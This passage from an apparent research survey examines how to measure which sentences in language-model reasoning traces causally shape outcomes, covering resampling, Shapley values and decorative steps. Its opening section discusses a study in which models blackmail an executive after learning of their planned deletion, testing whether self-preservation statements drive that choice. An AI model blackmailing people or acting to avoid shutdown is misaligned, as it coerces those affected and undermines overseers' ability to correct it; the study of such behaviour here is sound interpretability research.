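Ordinary counterfactual importance was fairly uniform across these categories, so it couldn't show which kinds of sentence led to blackmail. The new measures did differ between categories. Self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience in all four models, and their content disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling. Their counterfactual++ importance was also very low, at about 0.001 to 0.003. Plan sentences scored higher, and in a 2026 presentation Macar and colleagues report higher resilience and importance for leverage sentences too. Inserting self-preservation sentences into traces hardly changed the rate of blackmail, whether they came from the model itself or elsewhere. Macar and colleagues conclude that the self-preservation sentences look more like rationalisations than causes, and that the decision comes from noticing the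 leverage and forming a plan.

When two outcomes are evenly split, a KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003 nats corresponds to a shift of only two to four percentage points. Values this low are hard to interpret because, with an even split, chance alone would produce an average KL divergence of about 0.01 between two sets of 100 rollouts from the same prefix. Averages below that suggest that nearly all rollouts ended the same way with or without the sentence, or that the researchers pooled rollouts before comparing them. If blackmail was already close to certain, any sentence would score low. The ranking of the categories is therefore better evidence than the values.

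One labelling rule makes the low ranking of self-preservation more convincing. GPT-4.1-mini was instructed to label plans that emphasised survival as self-preservation. The self-preservation category therefore included some plans, which should have raised its score if plans matter, but it still came last.

The prompt is a bigger problem for the conclusion about motives. Resampling can remove a statement about survival from the trace, but the prompt still contains the emails announcing the deletion and an instruction to analyse, before choosing a strategy, what the situation implies for the agent's ability to keep pursuing its goals. This material could lead a model to act to prevent its deletion without writing that it wants to survive. The written sentence would then be redundant, and its low score would be weak evidence about the motive. Testing the motive would require changing the prompt,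 for instance by removing the threat of deletion but keeping the affair.

Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and do not claim that it settles whether self-preservation occurs in current models, because they analyze only text, which may not match the model's internal representations. They still consider it suggestive, since a model working through a complex situation often has to write out its goals and conclusions to use them. They also note that they focused on specific prompts and did not study self-preservation outside the blackmail scenario.

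### Selecting traces by what they lack

The higher score for plans has a different weakness. If the agent writes that it plans to threaten the executive with exposure, the rollouts in which nothing similar ever appears are mostly ones in which it never planned any blackmail. Few of them will end in blackmail, so the score is bound to be high. The score confirms that the models seldom blackmail anyone without first writing down a plan, which is useful for monitoring, but it doesn't show that the agent made its decision at this sentence.

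More generally, traces that lack a piece of content may differ from other traces in many ways. Suppose that a coding agent's first new sentence after the cut commits it to working either thoroughly or hastily, with equal probability. Thorough rollouts succeed 80% of the time and hasty ones 20%. Thorough rollouts mention validating the patch 90% of the time and hasty ones 10%, but the mention itself has no effect. Half of all rollouts succeed, with or without a sentence about validation at the cut, so the sentence's true effect is zero. But of the rollouts that never mention validation, 90% are hasty, and only 26% succeed. Counterfactual++ importance would compare 26% with 50% and give the sentence 0.12 nats instead of zero.

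The theory of causal models separates these two operations. In *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, Galhotra and Halpern (2024) define an intervention on a variable as setting its value and cutting its links to whatever normally determines it. Conditioning keeps those links and selects the cases in which the variable happened to take that value. The difference hardly matters for the first sentence after the cut, because that sentence depends only on the shared prefix and on chance, so selecting rollouts by it is like assigning it at random. The tenth sentence after the cut also depends on the nine new sentences before it, so selecting rollouts by it means selecting by those sentences too.

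The same bias makes the null result for self-preservation somewhat stronger. Unrelated differences between the selected rollouts and the others would normally raise the score, but it stayed near zero. A real effect could produce a score near zero only if the selection happened to cancel the effect out.

### Rejecting each recurrence

There are two ways to obtain a trace in which the content never appears. The researcher can generate complete rollouts from the original cut and discard every one that contains the content. Or, as in the resilience procedure, the researcher can cut a rollout where the content returns, keep the text before that point and redraw only the rest. The two methods produce different mixtures of traces, so the second is not just a faster version of the first. In the example of the thorough and hasty agent, the mixtures are as follows.

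| Rollouts counted | Thorough | Hasty | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rollouts | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Only complete rollouts that never mention validation | 10% | 90% | 26% |
| All rollouts, redrawn at each mention of validation | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Redrawing gives the right answer here because the agent commits to one way of working before it mentions validation. The researcher keeps the thorough rollouts and removes only the mention, whereas discarding complete rollouts removes most of the thorough ones.

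Researchers who constrain language models to a fixed output format know this difference well. *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) gives a minimal example in which the only permitted texts are "a" and "ba". The model starts with "b" 40% of the time, but then writes the required "a" only 1% of the time. When it starts with "a", it stops correctly 10% of the time. If the software blocks forbidden tokens one at a time, 40% of the finished texts start with "b". If it generates complete texts and discards the forbidden ones, about 6% of the remaining texts do.

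In that field, the distribution obtained by discarding complete texts is usually the goal, because it preserves the relative probabilities of the permitted texts. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, treat the result of step-by-step blocking as a distortion to correct. The goal is different for a causal question. Someone who asks what would happen if the agent never mentioned validation wants to change only that and leave the agent's general approach as it was. Redrawing comes closer to this than discarding complete texts does.

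But redrawing can force the model into odd text. Lipkin and colleagues describe a model that can't use words of more than five letters and has already written "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg". Every token so far was acceptable, but there is no good way to continue. The same could happen to a coding agent if it writes that it can't tell which module is at fault without seeing the bug happen, and the researcher then rejects every continuation that proposes to reproduce the bug. Each sentence in the resulting trace may be on-policy, even if the model would almost never write the whole trace. If the agent then fails, the cause may be the awkward position it was put in rather than the missing test.

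Lipkin and colleagues detect dead ends by estimating, at each step, how much of the model's probability goes to permitted continuations. A researcher measuring importance could similarly record how often the removed content returned at each cut. Multiplying the chances of avoiding it at each cut in a trace gives a weight, which is very small for traces the model would rarely produce. Weighting the redrawn traces this way also gives the same mixture as discarding complete rollouts. In the example, thorough rollouts get a weight of 0.1 and hasty ones 0.9, which turns the even split back into one to nine.

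Macar and colleagues write the formula for counterfactual++ importance as a condition on complete traces, but they use the resilience procedure to find the rollouts that meet it. The two descriptions match only if every path is equally likely to bring the content back. Reporting both versions would help, because a large gap between them indicates that the selected traces differ in other ways.

Both methods need many samples when the removed content keeps coming back. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that discarding complete texts doesn't guarantee how many must be generated to find an acceptable one. If the content returns in 95% of continuations, either method needs about 20 continuations for each clean trace, although the redrawn ones are shorter. Macar and colleagues found that critical planning statements are hard to remove, so the steps with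 the largest effects are also among those that take the most computation to measure.

### When a different step does the same work

Even if a removed step's content stays out of the trace, the step's score can understate its importance because a step with different content can replace it. Suppose the coding agent learns which file to fix from a failing test, and also from a comment in the bug report that it copied into its notes. Either clue is enough, so removing one changes nothing while the other is still there. Both steps score zero, and a reader might cut both and find that the agent fails.

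*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* also attributes its failed deletion experiments to this kind of redundancy. Four different ways of altering a single step gave highly correlated results, which suggests that the kind of alteration was not the problem. In its main experiments, the paper instead keeps only a chosen group of steps and tests whether that group is sufficient for the answer. In the two-clue example, this test would show that each clue is enough without the other.

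*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* reports that, on ten questions, removing steps that seemed dispensable was followed by a rise in the average score of the remaining steps from 0.41 to 0.88, and in the lowest score from 0.21 to 0.67. Part of this rise is automatic, because removing low-scoring steps raises the average. Redundancy would also raise the scores, because a step becomes necessary once its substitute is gone.

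Gao proposes using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work among its contributors. For a trace, the method starts with no steps, adds them one at a time, and credits each step with the resulting change in the outcome. A step's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. In the example, whichever clue is added first raises success from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each clue comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5, whereas removing one clue at a time gave both 0.

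The general formula for step i among n steps is

Shapley value of i = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other steps, s is the number of steps in S, and v(S) is the success rate when only the steps in S are present. The factor in front of each term is the share of orders in which exactly the steps in S are added before step i.

Shapley values always add up to the difference between the result with all the steps and the result with none, so they are easy to read as shares of the result. But they don't show why a step got its share. If the agent needed both clues and failed with only one, each would again get 0.5, while single removal would give 1 and 1. A reviewer would want to know which case applies, because it is safe to cut one of the clues only if they are interchangeable. Reporting the single-removal scores alongside the Shapley values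 distinguishes the two cases. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) takes a more direct approach, splitting the information that two steps carry about the final answer into unique, redundant and synergistic parts. The two interchangeable clues would have a large redundant part, and two clues that work only together would have a large synergistic part.

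Gao used Shapley values to find out which earlier numbers in an arithmetic trace a later number depends on. If a model reads a value from three places in the text and uses the most common one, changing one place has little effect, but each place gets a Shapley value of one third. On one example text, the credit was more spread out for more capable models. Its entropy was 0.80 nats for text-davinci-001, 0.97 for GPT-3.5 and 1.13 for GPT-4, equivalent to an even split among about 2.2, 2.6 and 3.1 earlier numbers. If the pattern holds beyond this text, removing one step at a time will miss more dependencies in more capable models.

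### The cost of Shapley values, and the texts they require

A Shapley value depends on every subset of the steps, and n steps have 2ⁿ subsets. The four-step repair plan has 16. A trace of 30 steps has more than a billion, and one of 144 sentences, the average length in the *Thought Anchors* experiments, has about 2 × 10⁴³. Each subset also needs several rollouts, since its outcome varies from run to run. Researchers therefore estimate the values from a sample of subsets. *SalaMAnder* (2025) further reduces the number of subsets by using whole mathematical expressions, rather than tokens, as the units.

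Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillShapley*, ran every subset of the blocks in three short instruction documents for agents. The documents had 9, 10 and 11 blocks, which meant 512, 1,024 and 2,048 versions. Removing one block at a time and testing each block alone both produced many tied scores, but the Shapley values differed from block to block. In a scheduling task, a block on when to consider a different machine had a value of about 0.12. In another document, a remark that something "happens due to spell-check" and similar causes had a value of −0.02.

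The ties are weaker evidence of redundancy than they seem. Liu, Zhang and colleagues ran each version on only three test cases, so the success rate could change only by multiples of one third, which alone made ties likely. They also checked the rankings by removing the top-ranked blocks and averaging success over all the versions without them. Success fell fastest with the Shapley ranking. But Shapley values are also averages over many such versions, so this check favours them over single removal, which uses only the full document with one block missing.

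The subsets also include texts that no model would write. Gao replaced numbers with underscores and acknowledged that the model's behaviour on such text may not be representative. A commenter objected that Shapley values assume contributors can join in any order, although order matters in language. The order of joining need not match the order on the page, which answers part of the objection. Liu, Zhang and colleagues, for instance, kept the remaining blocks in their original order in every version.

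The rest of the objection is harder to answer for a model's own trace, because later steps often exist only because of earlier ones. For example, one of the subsets would contain "the error message points to the parser" without the test that produced the message. The model would then be given a sentence it could hardly have written at that point. If the model instead regenerates everything after a removed step, the later steps change, and the fixed set of steps that Shapley values require no longer exists. Written instructions avoid this problem because all their steps exist before the agent starts. But Liu, Zhang and colleagues warn that removing one step from a tightly linked sequence of instructions may make the whole sequence fail, so a large value may show only that every step in the sequence is necessary.

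A more modest test for a model's own trace still uses resampling. The researcher picks two steps that look like substitutes and redraws the continuation whenever the content of either one appears. If success falls only when both are missing, each step made up for the other's absence. The repair plan has only six pairs to test, while a trace of 144 sentences has 10,296, and testing pairs would still miss any group of three steps that can all replace one another.

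## Which kinds of steps have the most influence?

Scoring every sentence of a long trace takes thousands of rollouts, so it would help to know in advance which kinds of steps tend to matter most. If plans usually mattered more than calculations, for instance, someone checking an agent's trace could start with the plans. Researchers have sorted steps by their role in the reasoning and compared the influence of each kind, but their rankings disagree. One study of mathematics problems ranked planning and expressions of doubt highest, another ranked other kinds of steps above planning, and a small study of legal verdicts found that the most influential sentences mostly recalled facts.

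### Eight kinds of sentence

Bogdan and colleagues produced the ranking with planning at the top. They used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning traces from the larger DeepSeek-R1. They ran it ten times on each of 1,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and chose ten hard problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. The outcome on such problems is uncertain at the start, so a sentence can change it. For each problem, they took one trace with a correct final answer and one with an incorrect answer. The 20 traces averaged about 4,200 tokens.

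GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, then sorted the sentences into eight categories. The examples below come from the trace for the base-16 problem, except for the last one, which is invented. In that trace, "bits" are binary digits.

| Category | Share of sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Active computation | 32.7% | "So, 6×65536=393216" |
| Fact retrieval | 20.1% | "Each digit represents a power of 16." |
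| Plan generation | 15.5% | "Let me compute each term" |
| Uncertainty management | 14.0% | "There's a discrepancy here." |
| Result consolidation | about 15%, including self-checking | "That's five digits in total." |
| Self-checking | included above | "Wait, let me check my calculations again." |
| Problem setup | 2.4% | "I need to find out how many bits the base-16 number 66666 has" |
| Final answer emission | 0.7% | "Therefore, the answer is 19" (invented) |

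A simple classifier that had access only to the reasoning model's internal activations correctly identified 74% of the computation sentences and 79% of the uncertainty sentences, which suggests that the categories are not just a product of GPT-4o's labeling. But the rarest categories contain very little data. In 20 traces of about 144 sentences each, a category that makes up 0.7% of sentences has only about 20, and one that makes up 2.4% has about 70.

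### How the measure changes the ranking

Bogdan and colleagues first scored the sentences by the older method, forcing the model to answer immediately 100 times at each sentence. They measured the KL divergence between the distributions of answers just before and just after each sentence, and active computation sentences scored highest.

They then calculated counterfactual importance, for which the model finishes its reasoning. Planning and uncertainty management now scored higher than computation and fact retrieval. Of the rarer categories, problem setup had a moderately high score, self-checking a lower one, and final answer emission the lowest.

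An invented example shows how the order can change. Suppose a model writes a plan and then, in nearly every rollout, carries out the calculation it calls for. If we force an answer just before or just after the plan, the model is right 10% of the time, because it hasn't calculated anything yet. If we force an answer after the calculation, it is right 90% of the time. Measured with forced answers, the whole gain of 80 percentage points comes from the calculation.

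Now suppose we let the model finish its reasoning instead, and it succeeds 40% of the time from just before the plan, 88% from just after it and 90% from just after the calculation. With full rollouts, the plan gets 48 points of credit and the calculation gets two, because the model will almost certainly do the calculation anyway once the plan is in the prefix.

Forced answers show when the text first contains what the model needs to answer. Full rollouts are more useful for deciding where to intervene in a trace, because they show when the result became likely.

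A sentence's position may explain part of the counterfactual ranking, because an early sentence has more chance to change an outcome that is still undecided. Problem setup comes about a tenth of the way through a trace on average, self-checking tends to come in the second half, and final answers come about nine tenths of the way through. Comparing planning with computation at the same point in the trace, or at the same success rate, would separate the effect of a sentence's function from that of its position.

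### The sentence that turned the base-16 trace

The base-16 problem shows a plan having this kind of effect. The model first uses a shortcut that gives 20 binary digits. Sentence 9 is a question about whether each base-16 digit always takes four binary digits, and the answer in sentence 10 is that it probably does. In sentence 12, the model correctly writes that it should convert the number, or at least check whether a leading zero might affect the count. The proposal in sentence 13 is to calculate the value in decimal and find how many binary digits that value needs.

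The sharp rise in correct rollouts comes at sentence 13, which has the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. A reader might well choose sentence 12 as the turning point instead, since it mentions the leading zero on which the problem depends.

Bogdan and colleagues list five sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13 when they resampled it:

| Replacement for sentence 13, in paraphrase | Final answer |
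|---|---|
| The first digit is 6, which is 0110 in binary | Wrong |
| Try converting the number to decimal first | Right |
| Try converting the first few digits to binary | Wrong |
| Think about the conversion process | Wrong |
| Try converting the number step by step | Right |

The failures suggest why considering leading zeros was not enough to get the right answer. If the model converts digit by digit, it writes each 6 as 0110, and the five groups of four digits seem to confirm the wrong answer of 20. If it instead converts 66666 from base 16 to decimal, it gets 419,430, which lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹ and so needs 19 binary digits.

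Forcing an answer right after sentence 13 doesn't reveal the change of course because the only answer in the text at that point is 20. The model calculates 19 in sentence 41 but doesn't settle on it. It identifies the conflict with its earlier answer and repeats the whole conversion, with the correct answer still unresolved in sentence 71. The rollouts don't all end correctly until after sentence 73.

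Most of the replacements for sentence 13 also propose a way to proceed, so sentence 13 scores highly because it proposes a better method, not because the trace would otherwise have lacked a plan. Across all 20 traces, though, the model often replaced planning sentences with sentences from other categories, so planning scores combine the effect of having a plan with the effect of choosing a particular one. The model usually replaced expressions of uncertainty with other expressions of uncertainty, so their high scores mainly show that it matters which doubt the model raises. They are little evidence that a model would do better by doubting more often.

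### Calculations and checks can redirect a trace too

Individual calculations can still influence the rest of the text, even though computation has a low average score. In the problem about page numbers in a 488-page book, the model calculates that there are 89 more 4s than 8s. The correct answer is 90, because 4 appears 49 times in the units place and the model counted 48. The subtraction that yields 89 makes several later checks more likely, by 0.16 to 0.28.

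One of those checks strongly influenced how the trace ended but did not address the mistake, which was in the units place. Sentence 83 starts another check of the hundreds place for 4s, "just to be thorough", although that place was already right. This sentence raises the probability that the model later writes "Correct. And for the tens place..." by 0.43, and the probability of the sentence stating its final answer by 0.41.

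An earlier calculation had the opposite effect on checking. When the model wrote that each of the first four blocks of page numbers in the eighties contributes ten 8s in the tens place, it became 0.16 less likely to go through every step again later. These effects are on later sentences rather than on the answer, so they don't contradict the category ranking. But they show that a calculation can change the rest of a trace when its result looks odd or reassuring.

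### The same ranking in a second model

Bogdan and colleagues repeated the experiment with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from a different family. They used the same ten problems, sampling settings and numbers of traces and rollouts. Planning and uncertainty management again had higher counterfactual importance than computation and fact retrieval.

This makes it unlikely that the ranking is a quirk of one network. But both models learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, and the researchers used the same problems and categories for both, so the ranking could still be specific to R1's reasoning style or to those ten problems. There is some support outside mathematics from the blackmail study, where Macar and colleagues found that plans ranked above statements of self-preservation.

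### A different ranking in Qwen3 models

Du and colleagues studied many more traces, and planning did not rank first in any of the groups they compared. They took 30 problems from each of six benchmarks. Three were the 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, a difficult competition for secondary-school students. The others were AMC 23 (an easier competition), MATH500 (a selection of problems from MATH) and GSM8K (grade-school word problems).

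The researchers used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. For the main experiments, they turned off the models' thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before answering. Each model answered each problem ten times, giving 1,800 traces per model. They also ran the smallest model with thinking mode on, but only on AIME 24, AIME 25 and GSM8K. To limit computation, they left out traces of more than 600 steps, which removed about a fifth of the thinking traces.

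Du and colleagues split the traces at blank lines and drew 50 rollouts per step. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, sorted the steps into functional categories based on those of Bogdan and colleagues. Du and colleagues then counted the load-bearing steps in each category instead of averaging scores. A step was load-bearing if it was at least 95% likely to have changed the probability of the trace's own final answer by more than ten percentage points, in either direction.

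The categories with the highest share of load-bearing steps in Qwen3-1.7B, averaged over AIME 24, AIME 25 and GSM8K, were as follows.

| Thinking mode | Traces with a correct answer | Traces with an incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Uncertainty management and self-checking | Final answer emission |
| On | Active computation and uncertainty management | Final answer emission, with several other categories also contributing |

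With thinking mode off, the model rarely expresses uncertainty or checks its work, so the estimates for those categories are less certain. The pattern held when Du and colleagues averaged over all six benchmarks. The rankings were also largely the same across the three model sizes on the harder benchmarks, but not on GSM8K.

Du and colleagues suggest that, with thinking mode off, the model often invents a wrong answer at the very end instead of building towards it. But the model may instead have reasoned its way to the wrong answer by making a slip in the last calculation. Du and colleagues excluded the step that formally states the answer, so the "final answer" steps in this ranking are presumably earlier ones that announce a result. Because a step can be a whole paragraph, one of these may also contain the last calculation, and a slip there will give the step a high score.

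The path to a wrong answer also differed between the two modes. With thinking mode on, the probability of the wrong answer climbed gradually in 59% of incorrect traces, and a single step accounted for at least half of the climb in only 24%. With thinking mode off, sudden climbs were slightly more common than gradual ones, at 48% to 56% depending on the model's size. Counting load-bearing steps is more informative for sudden climbs than for gradual ones, because many small changes can add up to a wrong answer without any of them passing the threshold.

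### Why the two rankings differ

The studies agree more than their headline results suggest. Uncertainty management ranks at or near the top in influence in Bogdan and colleagues' results and in correct traces from both of Qwen3's modes. The studies disagree about planning, and about computation in thinking mode.

Labelling could account for some of it. Bogdan and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to label proposals of alternative plans as uncertainty management. But GPT-4o labelled sentence 13 of the base-16 trace, which begins with "Alternatively", as planning. It labelled sentence 12 as uncertainty management, although that sentence also proposes converting the number. Two of the eight sentences labelled as planning in the published transcript are explanations rather than plans, including "Ah, perhaps because leading zeros are not counted". A different labelling model could easily move influential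 steps from one category to the other.

Ranking types of steps by their average effect can also give a different order from ranking them by how often their effect exceeds a threshold. Suppose 2% of plans change the success rate by 50 percentage points, 5% of calculations change it by 12 points, and the rest of both have no effect. The average effect is 1 point for plans and 0.6 for calculations, so plans rank first. But if we count the steps with effects above ten points, calculations rank first, with 5% compared to 2% of plans. Planning could therefore rank first by average but not by threshold if plans rarely matter but have a large effect when they do.

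Du and colleagues also required each change to be attributable to exactly one step. They discarded about a quarter of the changes that were large enough because they couldn't tell which of several neighbouring steps had caused them. This could understate the influence of plans spread over two or three steps, although nobody has measured whether it does.

The meaning filter in counterfactual importance could shift the ranking in either direction. If the model redoes a calculation and gets a different number, the new sentence has almost the same wording as the old one. The filter will probably discard the rollout as a repeat, although a different number is what would make the calculation matter. Advantage, the measure Du and colleagues used, keeps these rollouts, which should raise the scores of calculations. But it also keeps true repeats, which lower the score of any step the model tends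 to write again. Bogdan and colleagues found the model produced a different meaning less often for calculations than for plans, so true repeats should lower the scores of calculations more than those of plans.

Step length is another plausible cause. If a paragraph begins with "let me convert this to decimal" and then does the conversion, it will probably be labelled as computation. Since the advantages of neighbouring sentences add up, the paragraph's score includes whatever the planning sentence contributed, and that influence would be credited to computation. This should matter most with thinking mode off, when models write fewer and presumably longer steps. On AIME problems in thinking mode, traces had a median of about 300 steps, so many of those steps may be only a sentence or two.

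A difference in ability also seems a plausible explanation, because small models make more arithmetic errors. A model with 1.7 billion parameters may succeed or fail depending on whether it does a calculation correctly, while a model with 14 billion can usually do the calculation and needs to choose the right one. The stable rankings from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters count against this explanation, but they come from traces with thinking mode off. Du and colleagues report no such comparison for thinking mode, where computation ranked highest. Training may also matter more than size, since planning still ranks near the top for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which is no bigger than the largest Qwen3 model.

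Finally, the studies used problems of different difficulty. Bogdan and colleagues chose only problems that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and took one correct and one incorrect trace from each. Du and colleagues used problems ranging from easy to hard. Traces on AIME problems almost always had at least one load-bearing step, while those on GSM8K and MATH500 had one less often. A model's correct traces also come disproportionately from problems that are easy for it, so part of the difference between correct and incorrect traces may be due to problem difficulty. Difficulty less easily explains why planning did not rank at the top with thinking mode off, because this held across all six benchmarks.

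No one has varied these factors one at a time. The most direct test would use the public rollouts from *Thought Anchors*. Researchers could group the sentences into paragraphs, score each paragraph by advantage, and count those above ten percentage points. If planning no longer ranked highest, the method would explain the difference; otherwise, the models or the problems would be the more likely cause.

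Even a settled ranking of step types would be only a rough guide to any particular trace. In the geometry problem from Du and colleagues, the two similar-looking sentences are both self-checks, but only one had any effect.

### Legal verdicts

In mathematics, unlike in most subjects, a single choice of method can decide whether an answer is right. *Understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, by JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz, applied the same approach to criminal cases, where the model has to weigh evidence. Their study was a five-day project at the end of a training course, so it is much smaller than the studies above.

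The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 92 fictional cases with ambiguous evidence. In one, the police find 47 grams of cocaine in a man's flat. The law presumes that anyone with more than 28 grams intends to sell it, but he says he bought in bulk for his own use. The reasoning model assists a judge and must return a verdict of guilty or innocent. They sampled ten traces per case and kept the 18 cases in which between three and seven of the verdicts were "innocent".

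They then resampled sentences from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using 100 rollouts per case. As a check, they ran a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on five cases, with only ten rollouts. The most influential sentences generally recalled facts, rather than stating plans or expressing uncertainty. JeaniceK and colleagues suspect the task explains the difference, because a legal judgment requires combining many facts, while a mathematical solution requires a strict sequence of planned steps.

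That explanation is reasonable, but a simpler one is that both models spent much of their traces retrieving facts and consolidating results. If most sentences recall facts, most of the influential sentences will probably recall facts too, even if a typical fact matters no more than a typical plan. Bogdan and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the average score per sentence in each category, so computation could rank low despite being the most common category. Showing that facts matter more than plans in law would require the same comparison.

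Another weakness of the check with the Qwen model is that it used few rollouts. JeaniceK and colleagues report that resampling some sentences changed the verdict rate by 40 to 100 percentage points. But if a verdict is equally likely to go either way and a sentence has no effect, two sets of ten rollouts will still differ by at least 40 points about one time in nine.

They also forced early verdicts, this time from R1-Distill-Llama-8B, by inserting "VERDICT:" after each sentence and comparing the model's scores for "innocent" and "guilty". In the cocaine case, a sentence about the large quantity and the drug paraphernalia moved the model strongly towards "guilty". The next sentence, which gave the defendant's explanation for the scale and the bags, moved it back to neutral. Both sentences look influential when measured by forced verdicts, but full rollouts could give them low scores, because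 once the paraphernalia has come up, the defendant's explanation may follow in almost every continuation.

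## How much of a trace is decorative?

Estimates of the share of steps with no real effect on the answer range from about 30% to about 98%, mostly because researchers use different thresholds. The low figure counts only steps with an effect close to zero, while the high one counts every step that moves the answer by less than ten percentage points. The methods also differ, and the lower figures come from one that doesn't use resampling.

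### The True-Thinking Score

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a step decorative if it looks useful but has little causal effect on the answer. To measure a sentence's effect, they cut the trace right after it, add the words "The final result is", and record the probability that the model gives to the answer it reached with the full trace. Then they shift the numbers in the sentence by up to three, or delete the sentence if it has no numbers, and measure the probability again.

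They make this comparison twice. The first time, they leave the earlier text intact, which shows whether the step was necessary. The second time, they also alter the numbers in all the earlier steps, which shows whether the step can lead the model to the answer with little support from the rest. The True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two effects:

True-Thinking Score = ½ × (|necessity effect| + |sufficiency effect|)

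Suppose, using invented figures, that a model gives the right answer a probability of 95% when a calculation is left intact and 65% when it is altered. The necessity effect is the difference, 0.3. When the earlier numbers are altered as well, the probabilities are 60% and 10%, so the sufficiency effect is 0.5. The score is the average of the two effects, 0.4.

The second comparison helps when one step can substitute for another, since altering one may matter only when the other is wrong. Zhao and colleagues found that the two effects often differ for the same step.

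In one of their examples, the decorative step is a check: the model simplifies a trigonometric expression to cot x, then confirms the result with another calculation. Altering the numbers in that calculation changed the probability of cot x by less than a hundred-billionth. The score can measure effects this small because it uses the model's probabilities directly. By comparison, two sets of 100 rollouts from an evenly split prefix typically differ by about six percentage points by chance alone.

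### What the score can miss

The score is precise, but a forced answer misses any effect that a step has only later in the trace. Sentence 13 of the base-16 trace was the turning point under resampling, but its True-Thinking Score would probably be close to zero. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps score higher on average, as one would expect of any measure based on forced answers.

A low score can also mean that the model corrected the altered number, as GPT-4 often did in Gao's experiment. The altered sentences are also off-policy, so the score doesn't compare a step with what the model would otherwise have written.

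The score can also be too high. Suppose a sentence only restates a result the model has calculated. Resampling would give it almost no influence, because the earlier text already contains that result. But if the researcher alters all the earlier numbers, that sentence may be the only place where the right result still appears, so its sufficiency effect could be large. Zhao and colleagues describe their method as a probe that picks out representative steps, not as a definitive account of the model's reasoning.

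### How many steps score near zero

On MATH, Zhao and colleagues counted the steps with a score of at most 0.005, meaning the two effects averaged no more than half a percentage point. These made up nearly 60% of steps for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Larger models generally had a smaller share, although Kimi-K2.6, with roughly a trillion parameters, had a larger share than the much smaller Nemotron model. Most of the low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations.

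Few steps had large effects. For a seven-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, the average step scored about 0.03 on AIME problems. Only 6.4% scored above 0.3, and 2.3% above 0.7.

Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that the cutoff of 0.005 may be too low. They averaged a model's internal activations over high-scoring steps, subtracted the average over steps that scored zero, and added the difference to the activations of other steps. This can make the model use a step that it would otherwise ignore. When they replaced the high-scoring steps with steps scoring below 0.03, adding the difference had almost no effect, which suggests that the model treats those steps much like steps that score zero. Raising the cutoff to 0.03 would make the decorative share larger.

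The same technique shows that whether a step is decorative depends on how the model uses it as well as on its wording. Zhao and colleagues applied it to altered steps that the seven-billion-parameter model had ignored on AMC problems. At the most effective layer, the model followed the error and lost the right answer in 55% of cases, compared with 4% for a random change of the same size. On a Llama model the figures were 17.6% and 3.5%. They also tried it where a model had written a correct check but kept a wrong answer from the earlier text. With the text of the check unchanged, the model at best recovered the right answer in about half of the cases.

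### Cutting the low-scoring steps

If decorative steps do nothing, a trace should work as well without them. Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces on MATH and gave the rest back to the model, which kept most of its accuracy. Accuracy fell slightly further when they removed the lowest-scoring 70%, but it fell quickly and severely when they removed the highest-scoring steps instead.

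This test is easier to pass than it looks, because high-scoring steps tend to come late. The shortened trace may well contain the result, so the model only has to read it. Even if the model gives the same answer, it may not have been able to write the remaining steps without the ones the researchers removed.

A training experiment comes closer to showing this. Zhao and colleagues trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 of its own traces from MATH, each with half the steps removed, and then had it solve new problems from scratch. The paper's headline claim that training shortened the reasoning by 66% is wrong. The average on MATH fell from 732 tokens to 488, a cut of one third, so 66% is roughly the share that remained.

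| Training | MATH accuracy | MATH tokens | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 732 | 76% | 349 |
| Traces without their low-scoring half | 88% | 488 | 87% | 279 |
| The model's own concise answers | 79% | 496 | 79% | 324 |

Shortening the reasoning by a third is still useful. The last row suggests that the choice of steps matters, since training on concise answers shortened the reasoning on MATH by almost as much but lowered accuracy by nine percentage points. The model now writes different traces, though, so the one-third reduction doesn't show that a third of any particular old trace was decorative.

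### Necessity and sufficiency by rollout

Another way to find removable steps is to replace a step and let the model continue from there. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach, building on definitions from Pearl's theory of causation. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that supplying a trace would turn a wrong answer into a right one. The probability of necessity is the chance that a right answer would have been wrong if a given step had been replaced and the later steps rewritten to follow from it. The probability of necessity and sufficiency is the chance that the answer is right with the original trace and wrong with the changed one.

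When the original trace is certain to give the right answer, the combined probability simplifies to

necessity and sufficiency = 1 − P(right answer after replacing the step)

Yu and colleagues first check that the trace reaches the right answer. They then replace a step with an alternative and have a model write several continuations, requiring the new text to differ in meaning from the original step and what followed it. A validation model grades each continuation on its answer and its coherence. The step's score is one minus the average grade. They drop steps that score below a chosen threshold and repeat the test until every remaining step passes. Because they repeat it, the test should remove only one of two interchangeable clues.

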